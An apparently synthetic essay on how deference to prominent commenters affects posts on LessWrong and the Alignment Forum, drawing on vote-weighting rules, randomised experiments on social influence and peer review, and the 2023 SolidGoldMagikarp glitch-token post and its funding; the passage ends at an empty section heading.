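# Deference to prominent commenters in alignment forum discussions

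## How a comment can change what happens to a post

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two linked public websites where much of the research on AI alignment, which tries to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values, is first published and criticized. A reply from a researcher whose name most regular readers know can bring a newcomer's post readers, votes and eventually money. It can also persuade people that they don't need to read the post. Some of that influence comes from the reasons in the reply, and some comes from the commenter's reputation. Readers defer when they adopt a judgement because of who made it, without checking the reasons.

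### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who had liked the Sequences, his long series of essays on human reasoning. The site's declared subject is still rationality, but according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky started it partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for researchers. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

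Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators read each new user's first post and first comment before it goes live, hold submissions about AI to a higher standard, and may limit how often an account with very low karma can post. The Alignment Forum is much more selective. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership in 2021 at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. Working professionally on alignment is not enough to become a member. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and wait for a member or an administrator to promote the piece, or submit it to the Alignment Forum and wait for a decision.

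Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind both sites, defended this arrangement in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. He said researchers he consulted before the launch had told him almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum, and he described a member as closer to a curator than to an author. He was answering a complaint from a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. According to the original post, the student had applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. Habryka explained that the team does not answer applications but consults them when it next decides whom to invite. The student accepted that, but objected to the route through LessWrong, where an author can only post and hope that a member or moderator promotes the piece. The student thought it had been easier to get a safety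 paper into an AI conference and discuss it with other researchers than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum.

An unaffiliated researcher, someone doing alignment work without an employer, university or supervisor in the field, may get feedback only from the comment section, while a doctoral student has at least a supervisor and conference reviewers. The FAQ recommends LessWrong to unaffiliated researchers as the best place to start contributing and get feedback. Not all of them manage to do this. The outsider who wrote *Issue with AI alignment* wanted comments on an idea, but had trouble publishing it and ended up with a banned account.

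Four well-known figures appear repeatedly in disputes about such feedback: Yudkowsky, Habryka, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback. He also wrote one of the four introductory series that the FAQ recommends to beginners. Dai has written on LessWrong since its early years and persistently criticizes the field's strategy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai faults early AI safety researchers for neglecting the possibility that nobody can solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development.

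### Votes, scores and what readers see first

Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The sum of the votes is the item's karma, and karma decides how visible the item is. Authors accumulate karma too, from everything they have written. One click casts a normal vote. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which counts for more as the voter's own karma grows. These are some of the steps on the scale in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024:

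| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose three regulars, with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 karma, strong-downvote a post. They remove 10 + 11 + 13 = 34 points. Readers with less than 1,000 karma add one point each with a normal upvote, so it takes 34 of them to restore the score. Twelve readers with between 100 and 250 karma could restore it with strong upvotes. The scale flattens towards the top, where a voter with 500 times another's karma has a strong vote less than three times as large. In a comment under LessWrong's table, one user recalled that the weighting was meant partly to keep surges of new users from swamping the site and its culture.

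A new post is vulnerable for a different reason. Its score starts near zero, and by default the site hides posts at −5, even from the All Posts page, its general archive. The site strong-upvotes each new post on the author's behalf, so a post by someone with no karma starts at 1. A single strong downvote from a user with 1,000 karma, who need not be well known, takes it to −5. The same downvote would leave a post by someone with 10,000 karma at 3, because that post starts at 9.

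Comments have a second score that shows whether readers agree and does not count towards karma, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Posts have no such score, so a reader who thinks a newcomer's post is mistaken but worth discussing has to express both judgements in one vote or write a comment.

The layout lets names and scores influence readers before they reach the argument. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout pointed out that readers see the commenter's name in bold, then the karma, then the agreement score, and only then the text. Users can hide names in their settings, but few newcomers will know that. TurnTrout wanted the site to hide scores for a comment's first hour, so that one lucky early vote could not set off a run of others. Habryka objected that he reads perhaps a tenth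 of what he scrolls past and needs some way to choose. Another reply called the username "maybe the most important quality signal". Hardly anyone in the discussion doubted that names and scores steer attention, but participants disagreed about whether quick filtering justifies the bias.

### Four routes from a reply to a post's fate

A comment affects a post most directly by making it more visible. LessWrong's front page has a feed of recent discussion, so any reply can bring an old post back into view. A reply that earns votes quickly can also appear in a section called Popular Comments. The Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site that runs on the same software, tried out a section of that name in 2023. Its team described the section in *Forum update* (2023) as a selection of recent comments with high karma and other signs of quality. Cheng writes in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* that the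 section is valuable because it brings up discussions under posts that people might not otherwise see.

Wei Dai suggested that early visibility may have raised the score of one of his own comments. In November 2025 a researcher who writes as TsviBT published *The problem of graceful deference*, which called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from advanced AI but argued that people had deferred to him badly. Dai replied with a list of what he considered Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes. The two argued over whether Dai had understood the post, and another user defended Dai by citing his comment's score, 31 points from 15 votes, as a sign that readers valued it. Dai doubted this. He wrote that someone had strong-upvoted the comment immediately or almost immediately, which put it into Popular Comments, where people may have voted for it without knowing the context. The score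 is consistent with at least the first part of his account, since fifteen normal votes can total at most 30 points, so at least one vote was strong. Nobody outside the site's team can tell how many of the other votes came through the front page.

A comment can also change how people vote on the post it replies to. A sharp objection gives later readers a reason to downvote, and a prominent critic's own vote usually carries more weight. Praise from a prominent commenter may attract critics as well as admirers. One participant in the discussion of TurnTrout's proposal admitted to looking harder for flaws in highly rated posts, because refuting one earns more status than refuting an obscure post.

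A comment can also change what later readers think a post is about. TsviBT had asked how people can defer, as everyone sometimes must, without damaging a group's ability to think. Under Dai's comment, the discussion turned to whether Yudkowsky really was the best strategist, and other commenters proposed alternatives, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and a United Nations technology envoy. Dai later conceded that part of his questioning rested on a misunderstanding, and TsviBT, who had announced a ban on him for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", withdrew that description. By then the argument about Yudkowsky's rank filled much of the page. TsviBT's own wording had invited that argument, so Dai was not solely to blame, but a reader who arrived through Popular Comments would first have seen the post presented as a claim about Yudkowsky.

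Reputation has a slower effect. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced a profile page that shows a user's posts and comments as rows of small diamonds, in darker green for higher karma, so that visitors can quickly judge a stranger's record. A person is likely to become a member of the Alignment Forum only after several existing members are excited by their work, so members' public opinions of a newcomer are close to votes on admission. Employers and funders may read the same pages. TsviBT says that funders and organisations defer just as individuals do, which is plausible in a small field, but gives no example of a comment winning or losing someone a grant. Outsiders can also see less of how comments affect funding and hiring than of their other effects.

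### Deferring and being persuaded

Readers who defer to a reply and readers who are persuaded by it both agree with it, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. But a persuaded reader has followed the argument and would have accepted it from an unknown account. This difference matters because, as TsviBT explains in an earlier essay, *Dangers of deference* (2022), someone who copies an opinion doesn't get the detail that produced it, and so can't tell which new evidence should overturn it. Copied opinions also look like independent ones. Suppose a well-known researcher reads a post and points out an error, and ten people downvote the post because of that comment. The next visitor sees eleven people against the post, though only one has examined it. If the visitor joins them, the count rises to twelve without any new evidence. This is an information cascade, and it can create what TsviBT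 calls, in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a false impression that a question is settled.

Deference is still often sensible, because nobody can become an expert on every question that matters, and a commenter with a good record deserves a hearing before a stranger does. In an exchange under TurnTrout's post, one participant argued that it is rational to trust people whose past writing has proved accurate. Another replied that someone who relies on such signals has nothing to add, and that their vote only adds to the cascade. On that view, readers can reasonably use a commenter's reputation to decide what to read, but not how to vote. TsviBT proposes that people say so when they believe something mainly because Yudkowsky does, so that others can argue with Yudkowsky instead of with an apparent consensus.

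Dai thought this excused people too easily. He argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions first, and that several of Yudkowsky's judgements had looked wrong to him at the time. TsviBT replied that each of those questions would take a career by itself. TsviBT is probably right about strategy as a whole, but Dai's complaint is stronger in a comment section, because checking whether a reply answers a particular post may take an hour, and many voters have the training to do it.

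Deference alone does not show that a reply did damage, because we also need to know what would have happened to the post without the reply and whether the reply was right. A post that gets little attention after a famous critic dismisses it might have been ignored anyway, or its argument might have been hard to follow. A post that does well after a famous endorsement may have been about to do well without it. The order of events therefore can't establish whether the reply changed the outcome. Better evidence comes from the votes and readers a post had before the reply, from what happened to similar posts that drew no such reply, or from an experiment that assigns replies at random.

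Whether the critic is right matters just as much. If an argument does fail as the critic says, readers who defer to the critic save time, and the author loses only attention that the argument didn't deserve. If the critic is wrong, the same deference leads readers to overlook a good idea. It is hard to judge who is right in alignment because many arguments concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so a critic's verdict may go untested for years. Later agreement on the forum can't substitute for a test, because the people who agree may have got their opinion from the critic's comment.

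## A randomised test of first comments on LessWrong

The pseudonymous essayist gwern ran a randomised trial on LessWrong, described in *LW anchoring experiment* (2013), in which a coin toss decided whether the first comment under a post praised or condemned it. The trial covered only 17 posts and was inconclusive. But the random assignment meant that a post's quality could not influence which kind of comment it got, as it can when commenters choose what to write.

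### The coin and the second account

The idea for the test came from a chat on 27 February 2012. A user called Grognor had been reading LessWrong's highest-scoring posts and noticed that the first comment under them very often began by announcing an upvote. The first comment under a post that Grognor admired, but that had only 23 points, began "not upvoted". Grognor concluded that a first comment that announces a vote and gives reasons makes other readers vote the same way. Another participant, Boxo, had a different explanation that fit the old posts equally well. A post that many people want to upvote will also prompt some of them to say so, in which case the comment and the score have a common cause.

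That day gwern registered a second account, "Rhwawn", and gave it a history of ordinary comments and votes so it would pass for a normal user. Each time he published a post, he tossed a coin. Rhwawn then commented "Upvoted" on heads or "Downvoted" on tails, followed by a short reason. Thirty days later gwern recorded the post's score. He posted too rarely to collect much data alone, so he wrote to eight frequent authors and shared the password with those who agreed to do the same under their own posts. He thought this harmless, since the authors had volunteered and the coin was as likely to help as to hurt them, but he did not ask the readers whose votes he was measuring.

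The reasons came from a fixed list. Praise included "thorough citation of claims" and "just enough math", and criticism included "too many studies cited" and "not enough math". Gwern gave reasons because he expected, from experience, that readers would downvote a bare "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" until the site hid it. He didn't write carefully argued comments because their quality would have varied with his knowledge of each subject. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, replied under gwern's post that the one-line reasons made the comments look "insane", which might affect readers more than whether the comments were positive or negative. This is a serious weakness, because readers' responses to a verdict they dismiss as silly don't show how they would respond to a plausible one.

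Rhwawn announced votes but never cast them; gwern states that "no actual vote was made". Later summaries get this wrong. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) wrote in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that gwern's account upvoted or downvoted the posts at random. A real vote would have changed each post's score and so its place on the page, making it impossible to separate that effect from the effect of the comment's words. Because no votes were cast, any effect had to start with someone reading the comment.

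The trial was meant to last a year, but by September 2012 gwern had lost interest, partly because he had to keep writing genuine comments as Rhwawn to disguise the experimental ones, and this was putting him off posting at all. Some of the volunteers also stopped taking part, including Kaj Sotala, who admitted to forgetting about the trial after the beginning.

### Seventeen scores

The published data are short enough to give in full:

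| First comment | Posts | Scores after 30 days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 9 | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 21 | 19 |
| Positive | 8 | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |
| Positive, without the top post | 7 | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62 | 33 | 22 |

Posts whose first comment was praise scored on average more than twice as high as posts whose first comment was criticism. Much of the gap comes from one 120-point post by Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain and was among the site's most popular authors. Without that post, the praised posts average 33 points and their median drops to 22, barely above the criticised posts' median of 19. The remaining difference in averages depends on three posts with about 50 or 60 points each.

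A few large scores can dominate an average, so gwern used a rank test, which depends only on how often a post from one group outscores a post from the other. The praised post scored higher in 53 of the 72 possible pairings of a praised post with a criticised one, counting ties as half. If the comments had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.11). With Alexander's post excluded, the figure is one in five (p = 0.20). Neither result meets the usual standard of one in twenty.

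Another of his analyses, a Poisson regression, gave a p-value far below 0.001, but it shouldn't count for much. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the scores is about equal to their mean, so a group with a mean of 21 should have a variance near 21. The criticised posts have a variance of about 137. Ordinary differences between posts therefore look like strong evidence under this model.

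The experiment could only have detected a very large effect. Even without the outlier, the two means would have had to differ by about 19 points, nearly a doubling, to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. For this reason gwern regarded his p-values as weak evidence that first comments do matter, which seems fair. He also thought that a difference of ten points would have no serious consequences, such as driving away someone who should have stayed. That may be true of the frequent posters who took part, none of whose posts ended below 9. But a newcomer's post starts close to the score at which the site hides it, so ten points could decide whether anyone reads it.

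The test also had no control group of posts without a planted comment, so even a clear difference in scores would not have shown whether praise raised them or criticism lowered them.

Gwern estimated that the negative planted comments ended with an average score of about −6.4 and the positive ones with about −0.3, a difference much too large to be due to chance. He took this as a sign that the site was hostile to badly argued criticism but not to empty praise. Nesov had noticed that foolish but friendly comments tend to get voted back up to zero, and he called this a dangerous weakness because it rewards people who conform without thinking. The voting also affects how to read the main result, because by the time most people saw a negative comment from Rhwawn, they may have seen from its score that others had already rejected it.

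Rhwawn was not a prominent commenter, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about famous ones. MixedNuts, a participant in the discussion, explained why the difference could be large. Agreement that says little more than "I know, right?" is useful evidence when it comes from a respected member but noise when it comes from an unknown account. MixedNuts also worried that big names would end up applauding each other. A dismissal from someone like Christiano would probably not be voted down to −6, and readers would have some reason to believe it. The data from these 17 posts can't be used to work out how much more such a dismissal would move a post's score than Rhwawn's stock phrases did.

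### A much larger trial on a news site

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of early votes using 101,281 comments, a scale that LessWrong could not match. The comments were on a news site that they can't name for legal reasons but that, according to MIT News, operates much like Reddit. For five months, they randomly gave some comments a positive starting vote and others a negative one.

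The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched comment. The advantage accumulated, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and over time the two cancelled out.

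An artificial upvote might have worked merely by drawing more enthusiastic people to a comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team checked this by following the same users over time and seeing when each voted up, voted down or abstained. The altered scores drew more voters, but the team found little sign that they drew a different kind of voter. The share of upvotes did change within groups of similar users, so Taylor concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

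If a first comment on LessWrong had an effect of the same size, a post that would have reached 21 points would reach about 26. An experiment with 17 posts would almost certainly fail to detect that difference, so gwern's unclear result doesn't conflict with this clear one.

The result may not fully carry over to a forum about AI alignment. Herding appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics or IT, and IT is probably the closest to a technical forum. Duncan Watts, who did earlier work on social influence, told MIT News that users might have corrected downvotes because the site was generally friendly. A high score did not make a comment more visible on the news site, as Turner notes, but it does on LessWrong, so an early upvote could have a larger effect there. A more recent experiment, *Good Question!* (2026), gives upvotes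 at random to questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow. These votes both encourage the person who asked and change what everyone else sees, and the combined effect is a main subject of the study.

AI-simulated readers cannot yet replace such trials. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reran the first-vote test with 12 readers played by a language model, each of whom saw the running score before voting. The model could correctly predict that an early upvote attracts more upvotes. But all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, so the final scores of 13, 12 and 11 differed only by the vote the experimenters had planted.

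### Experts who see other experts' opinions

People who vote on a news site have little at stake and may know nothing about the subject. Alignment researchers might be harder to sway, and the closest evidence on people like them comes from peer review.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion among reviewers at ICML 2020, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Reviewers first write their reviews alone, then read each other's reviews and the authors' response, and then discuss the paper. The team chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other 789 they asked the least favourable. They later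 invited the reviewer at the other extreme to join, so that both sides would be heard.

The requests changed who opened the discussions enough to test for herding. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened had given the paper an average of 4.03 in the group where a supporter was asked to open and 2.76 in the group where a critic was asked. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.122). Average scores after the discussion were almost identical in the two groups. Only about half the discussions opened with the reviewer the team had chosen, which would dilute any effect, but an effect as large as the one found on the news site should still have shown up in the scores.

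Unlike forum readers, each reviewer had read the paper and committed to a score before the discussion began, which gave some protection against the first speaker's influence. The reviewers had already seen one another's reviews too, so the first speaker had little new to tell them. On LessWrong, a reader can see a famous researcher's objection before finishing the post.

Other people's opinions can still sway experts who have already committed to a score. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 staff of seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals in a 2017 competition. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores, presented as other reviewers', that were either all above or all below their own. These reviewers changed their score in 47% of cases, nearly always towards the invented ones and usually by one point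 out of eight. In the 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again, nobody changed it. The prizes depended on the original scores, so the deception cost no applicant any money.

These reviewers saw their colleagues' numbers but not their names or arguments. Some of their movement was sensible, since when several colleagues all disagree with you, that is evidence that you have missed something. Together, this result and the ICML result suggest that experts move towards their colleagues' views but are not much influenced by who speaks first.

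Criticism seemed to influence reviewers more than praise did. Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. The contrast with the news site, where the effect ran the other way, is weaker than it seems, because the invented scores could only point one way at the ends of the scale, so their direction was not random there. Among reviewers with middling scores, for whom the direction was random, higher and lower scores from others had about the same effect.

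The most cited tenth of the reviewers ("superstars" in the paper) changed their scores 24% less often than the rest. Since everyone was anonymous, nobody was deferring to them. But a group will still end up closer to its eminent members' opinions if the other members change their minds more readily. A prominent commenter on a forum could likewise prevail just by being slower to concede.

The closest randomised test of prominence itself took place at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, randomly split papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers could see each other's names during discussion in only one half. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, 242 in each half, a senior reviewer's original score was closest to the final decision for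 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. For junior reviewers, the figures were 25% and 29%.

Visible names seem to give senior people about ten percentage points more influence, although the evidence is thin (p = 0.04, in a study that tested several other questions). "Senior" here meant everyone from professors to research engineers, but not students or postdocs, and most of these people were surely not famous. The person who made the final decision could see the names in both halves of the study, so the extra influence presumably came through the reviewers' discussion. The study doesn't establish that this influence did harm, because nobody knows which decisions were correct, and the senior reviewers may have been right more often.

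### Sensible readers, unreliable crowd

It can be reasonable for each reader to follow a better-informed commenter but still bad for the forum if they all do. Suppose, for example, that half of all posts are good and half are bad. A well-known commenter judges a post correctly 80% of the time and an ordinary reader 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

A reader likes a post and then sees that the commenter has condemned it. If 500 of 1,000 posts are good, the reader likes a good post that the commenter wrongly condemns in 500 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 65 cases. The reader wrongly likes a bad post that the commenter rightly condemns in 500 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 140 cases. Only 65 of these 205 posts, or about 32%, are good, so the reader should expect the commenter to be right.

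Suppose 101 readers all reason this way and vote as the commenter did. The result looks like the verdict of 101 people, but it reflects only the commenter's judgement and is wrong 20% of the time. If the readers had ignored the commenter and voted on their own judgement, the majority would have been wrong only about 0.1% of the time, because it's very unlikely that 51 of them would make the same mistake. A majority vote of just seven independent readers would be about as reliable as the commenter.

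The crowd loses most of this advantage well before everyone defers:

| Readers out of 101 who copy the commenter | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 101 | 20% |

When the commenter is wrong, the 40 copied votes are so hard to outvote that the other 61 readers' votes make almost no difference. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* points out that people who choose a worse option because it is popular make it even more popular, so in practice the copying would also spread.

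The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on several assumptions. Real readers don't err independently. Many LessWrong users have read the same essays and may share blind spots, in which case 101 of them provide much less information than 101 independent opinions. Votes also differ in weight. And if only one in five newcomers' posts is good, a reader who likes a post the commenter condemned should put the chance that it is good at about 10% instead of 32%, which makes following the commenter even more tempting.

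The most important assumption for alignment is that ordinary readers do better than a coin toss. They may not do so on a difficult technical argument. If each reader were right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time, and the forum would do far better to copy the commenter. The example also leaves out the commenter's reasons. Readers who check those reasons may become more accurate without copying anyone, in which case the crowd benefits from the comment.

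### Hiding the scores

Turner's proposal in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* would in effect collect some independent votes before people could start copying earlier ones. He wanted to hide a new comment's karma and agreement score for an hour, and to move the author's name and both scores below the text so that people would read the comment first. He relied mainly on the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. He also discussed gwern's experiment, and fairly concluded that it counts against the idea that most voters simply follow the existing score, but not against a more moderate effect.

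Habryka had objected that readers need the scores to choose what to read. He doubted that clever design could solve this, because hiding what others think conflicts with helping people choose quickly. Turner replied that readers could glance at the bottom of a comment and scroll back up if the score was good. Habryka thought that too laborious for long comments, although LessWrong's front-page feed already works that way because it cuts comments short. Turner then partly conceded and began to favour showing only karma at the top, without voting buttons, and the full panel of karma and agreement score at the bottom, because he was more worried about readers adopting others' opinions than their estimates of quality.

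Habryka had another reason to keep early scores visible. He often sees posts and comments that a few people have downvoted for what he considers no good reason, and he uses a strong vote to bring them back towards zero, which requires seeing the score. Users of the news site corrected unfair downvotes in much the same way. But LessWrong hides posts whose scores fall far enough, so few people will see a post to correct its score unless someone does so early. Turner asked how Habryka could be sure that those downvotes weren't legitimate disagreement. Habryka said that he often withdraws his vote once others have upvoted the item, and that he only wants to reduce the effect of luck on scores near zero. By the end of the discussion, he was nearly persuaded to hide early scores on comments, but not on posts, where he thought a bad start did more damage.

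Hiding scores would reduce the influence of early votes more than that of prominent commenters. Readers would still see a well-known researcher's objection, and moving the name below the text would only delay them learning who wrote it. Another participant suggested an A/B test, showing the new layout to a random half of users to measure the size of the effect. Habryka replied that he had spent hundreds of hours trying to get such tests to work and had learned essentially nothing useful from them.

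## An endorsement: the SolidGoldMagikarp post of 2023

On 5 February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, whom few LessWrong regulars then knew, described a set of words that made OpenAI's GPT models behave bizarrely. The post has 676 points and 206 comments, and in March a grantmaker awarded Rumbelow $195,000 to start a research organisation. The finding was surprising, and anyone with access to ChatGPT could reproduce it in a minute, so the post had a good chance of spreading without praise from famous readers. The effect of endorsements is easier to see in the field's funding than in its votes.

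### Words the models could not repeat

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other strings of characters. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learns during training. One can picture an embedding as the token's position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

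Rumbelow and Watkins came across the odd tokens while looking for a way to identify the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. Both were fellows of SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. As *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) explains, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each, expecting a word that fitted the cluster. Instead the same few strings kept turning up, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens lay closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary, not to the origin of the space as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed.

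A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then moved to a version of GPT-3 whose randomness they could turn off, and asked it to repeat each string, using twelve slightly different wordings. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." For "guiActiveUn", it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although the same prompt should always get the same answer with the randomness off.

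To find the rest, they ran the whole vocabulary through the GPT-3 model and discarded every token it could repeat. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 tokens remained after this second test. Of these, 133 were truly strange, and the other 241 merely confused the model. For example, ChatGPT turned the fragment "ignty" into "sovereignty".

The authors suspected a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. The vocabulary text was scraped from the web and apparently included Reddit threads, gaming logs and the back ends of online shops. OpenAI chose the training text more carefully. A string that was common in the vocabulary text and almost absent from the training text would get its own token, but that token would appear so rarely in training that the model would never learn what to do with it.

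This explanation has held up. A LessWrong user who later reviewed the post wrote that the mechanism is now understood, and that the models had tied these rare tokens to more or less random features. However, the authors admitted that they had no good argument for why the tokens should gather near the centre, and in the largest GPT-2 model they found the tokens as far from the centre as possible.

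The reviewer believed that newer versions of the models had mostly lost the behaviour. But a developer who builds a tokenizer from one body of text and trains the model on another can create the same gap again. Tokens like those Rumbelow and Watkins found came to be called glitch tokens, and LessWrong users reported more of them in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 and in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in January 2025. In September 2025 another user drew on this work to infer what data OpenAI had used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss.

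### How quickly others took it up

LessWrong shows a post's total score but not when the votes came in, so outsiders can't compare the score before and after a particular comment. The dates of later posts are a better guide:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2023 | Rumbelow and Watkins publish the post |
| 6 February | They publish the technical details |
| 9 February | Another post uses the tokens to identify the original models behind OpenAI's Instruct series |
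| 14 February | The authors report that OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT, and publish a third post on where the tokens came from |
| 26 February | Another post proposes a mechanism for the tokens' effect in GPT-2 |
| March | The Long-Term Future Fund awards Rumbelow $195,000 |
| 15 April | Posts appear on the token "petertodd" and on odd tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Other people were using the discovery within four days, and OpenAI had apparently changed its product within nine. Neither reaction required trusting anyone's judgement. Readers who typed "SolidGoldMagikarp" into ChatGPT and got "distribute" back had checked the central claim themselves, so a famous researcher's approval could have added little.

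Commenters also checked other parts of the post, which they could test for themselves. One pointed out that a 2019 paper on "universal adversarial triggers" had already used optimised prompts to study language models, which made the post's method for finding prompts look less new. Another skimmed that paper and found nothing in it like the strange tokens. Commenters also cleared up why OpenAI's documentation described the embeddings as all having the same length when they plainly did not.

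Rough arithmetic also suggests that no single admirer can account for the score. A strong vote from someone with 500,000 karma adds 16 points, about 2% of the post's total. An early vote can attract others, but planted upvotes raised final scores by only 25% in the news-site experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. If early approval raised this post's score by the same proportion, the post would have reached about 540 points without that approval, still far above the 351 points of the most popular post that later linked to it. A famous person's recommendation could have a larger effect than an anonymous upvote, especially if it brought in readers from outside the forum, but the effect would have to be much larger to explain most of the post's success.

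### Where the money came from

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI, made its decision less than eight weeks after the post appeared. The $195,000 was one year of seed funding for Leap Laboratories, a new organisation that hoped to build tools for interpreting any kind of AI model. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains this grant and several others. Matthew Gray, who evaluated Rumbelow's application, was excited "primarily based on the strength of research work" that she had done with Watkins, and singled out the discovery of tokens like SolidGoldMagikarp. Gray also thought the case showed a general advantage of interpretability research, that other people can easily verify and replicate it.

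Gray mentions no endorsement by Yudkowsky or anyone else. A prominent comment could still have led Gray to the post or encouraged Rumbelow to apply, and either effect might not appear in an explanation of the grant. The timing allows for this. The fund's median response time was 29 days, so Rumbelow probably applied in February or early March, while people were still discussing the discovery. But Habryka, the head of LessWrong, was one of the fund's permanent managers, so the managers hardly needed a comment to alert them to one of the forum's most popular posts.

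Rumbelow might well have got some funding even without the discovery. The fund accepted half of the applications that it didn't reject at first sight, and it often paid MATS fellows to continue their work. Its other grants to fellows in this period include $24,000 for three months and $100,000 for a year. Rumbelow had also already chosen her subject. She had previously written a LessWrong post called *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*, and Leap Laboratories set out to do that kind of research.

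She may not have been new to the fund, either. The MATS website credits the SolidGoldMagikarp post to Cooper and Watkins, and gives the first author's name as Jessica Cooper (Rumbelow). In March 2022 the fund awarded $234,121 to a Jessica Cooper to trial a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. The matching name doesn't prove they are the same person. If they are, the fund had already awarded her a larger sum almost a year before the post, which could explain why her application got a serious hearing even without the discovery or any praise for it.

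Even so, $195,000 was about five times the fund's average grant, and Gray gave the discovery as the main reason for it. The research probably made a difference to Rumbelow's career, but it is much less certain that a comment did. Watkins kept writing about the subject on LessWrong. His April 2023 post about "petertodd", a token that had once prompted GPT-3 to spell out that nothing is fair in this world of madness, earned 193 points.

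In March 2023, the month of Rumbelow's grant, endorsements did visibly help another group of newcomers. Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues, who had also come through MATS, wanted to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in advanced AI systems. Their evaluator, Thomas Larsen, found their ideas reasonable but not "amazing", and was concerned that none of the four had an established research record. But they had strong references from Colin Burns, whose work they were extending, and from John Wentworth, a prominent alignment researcher on LessWrong. Larsen wrote that the references made him "a lot more excited about the project", and the fund awarded the group $167,480.

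Larsen doesn't say what he would have decided without the references. They may have been informative, since Wentworth was a MATS mentor and could have known the team's work first-hand. Praise from a stranger who has only skimmed a post is much less informative. A reference also goes directly to the person deciding on funding, without passing through voters as a forum comment does.

Habryka was more open about deferring. He recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme was established and very technical, although he had engaged little with its core and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and her contributions to other discussions, and warned that he was "substantially deferring to other people" about what the work would achieve. Larsen and Habryka gave more weight to other people's opinions because the value of the work they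 were judging was harder to see than Gray's result, which anyone can check.

### Short praise and long replies from Yudkowsky

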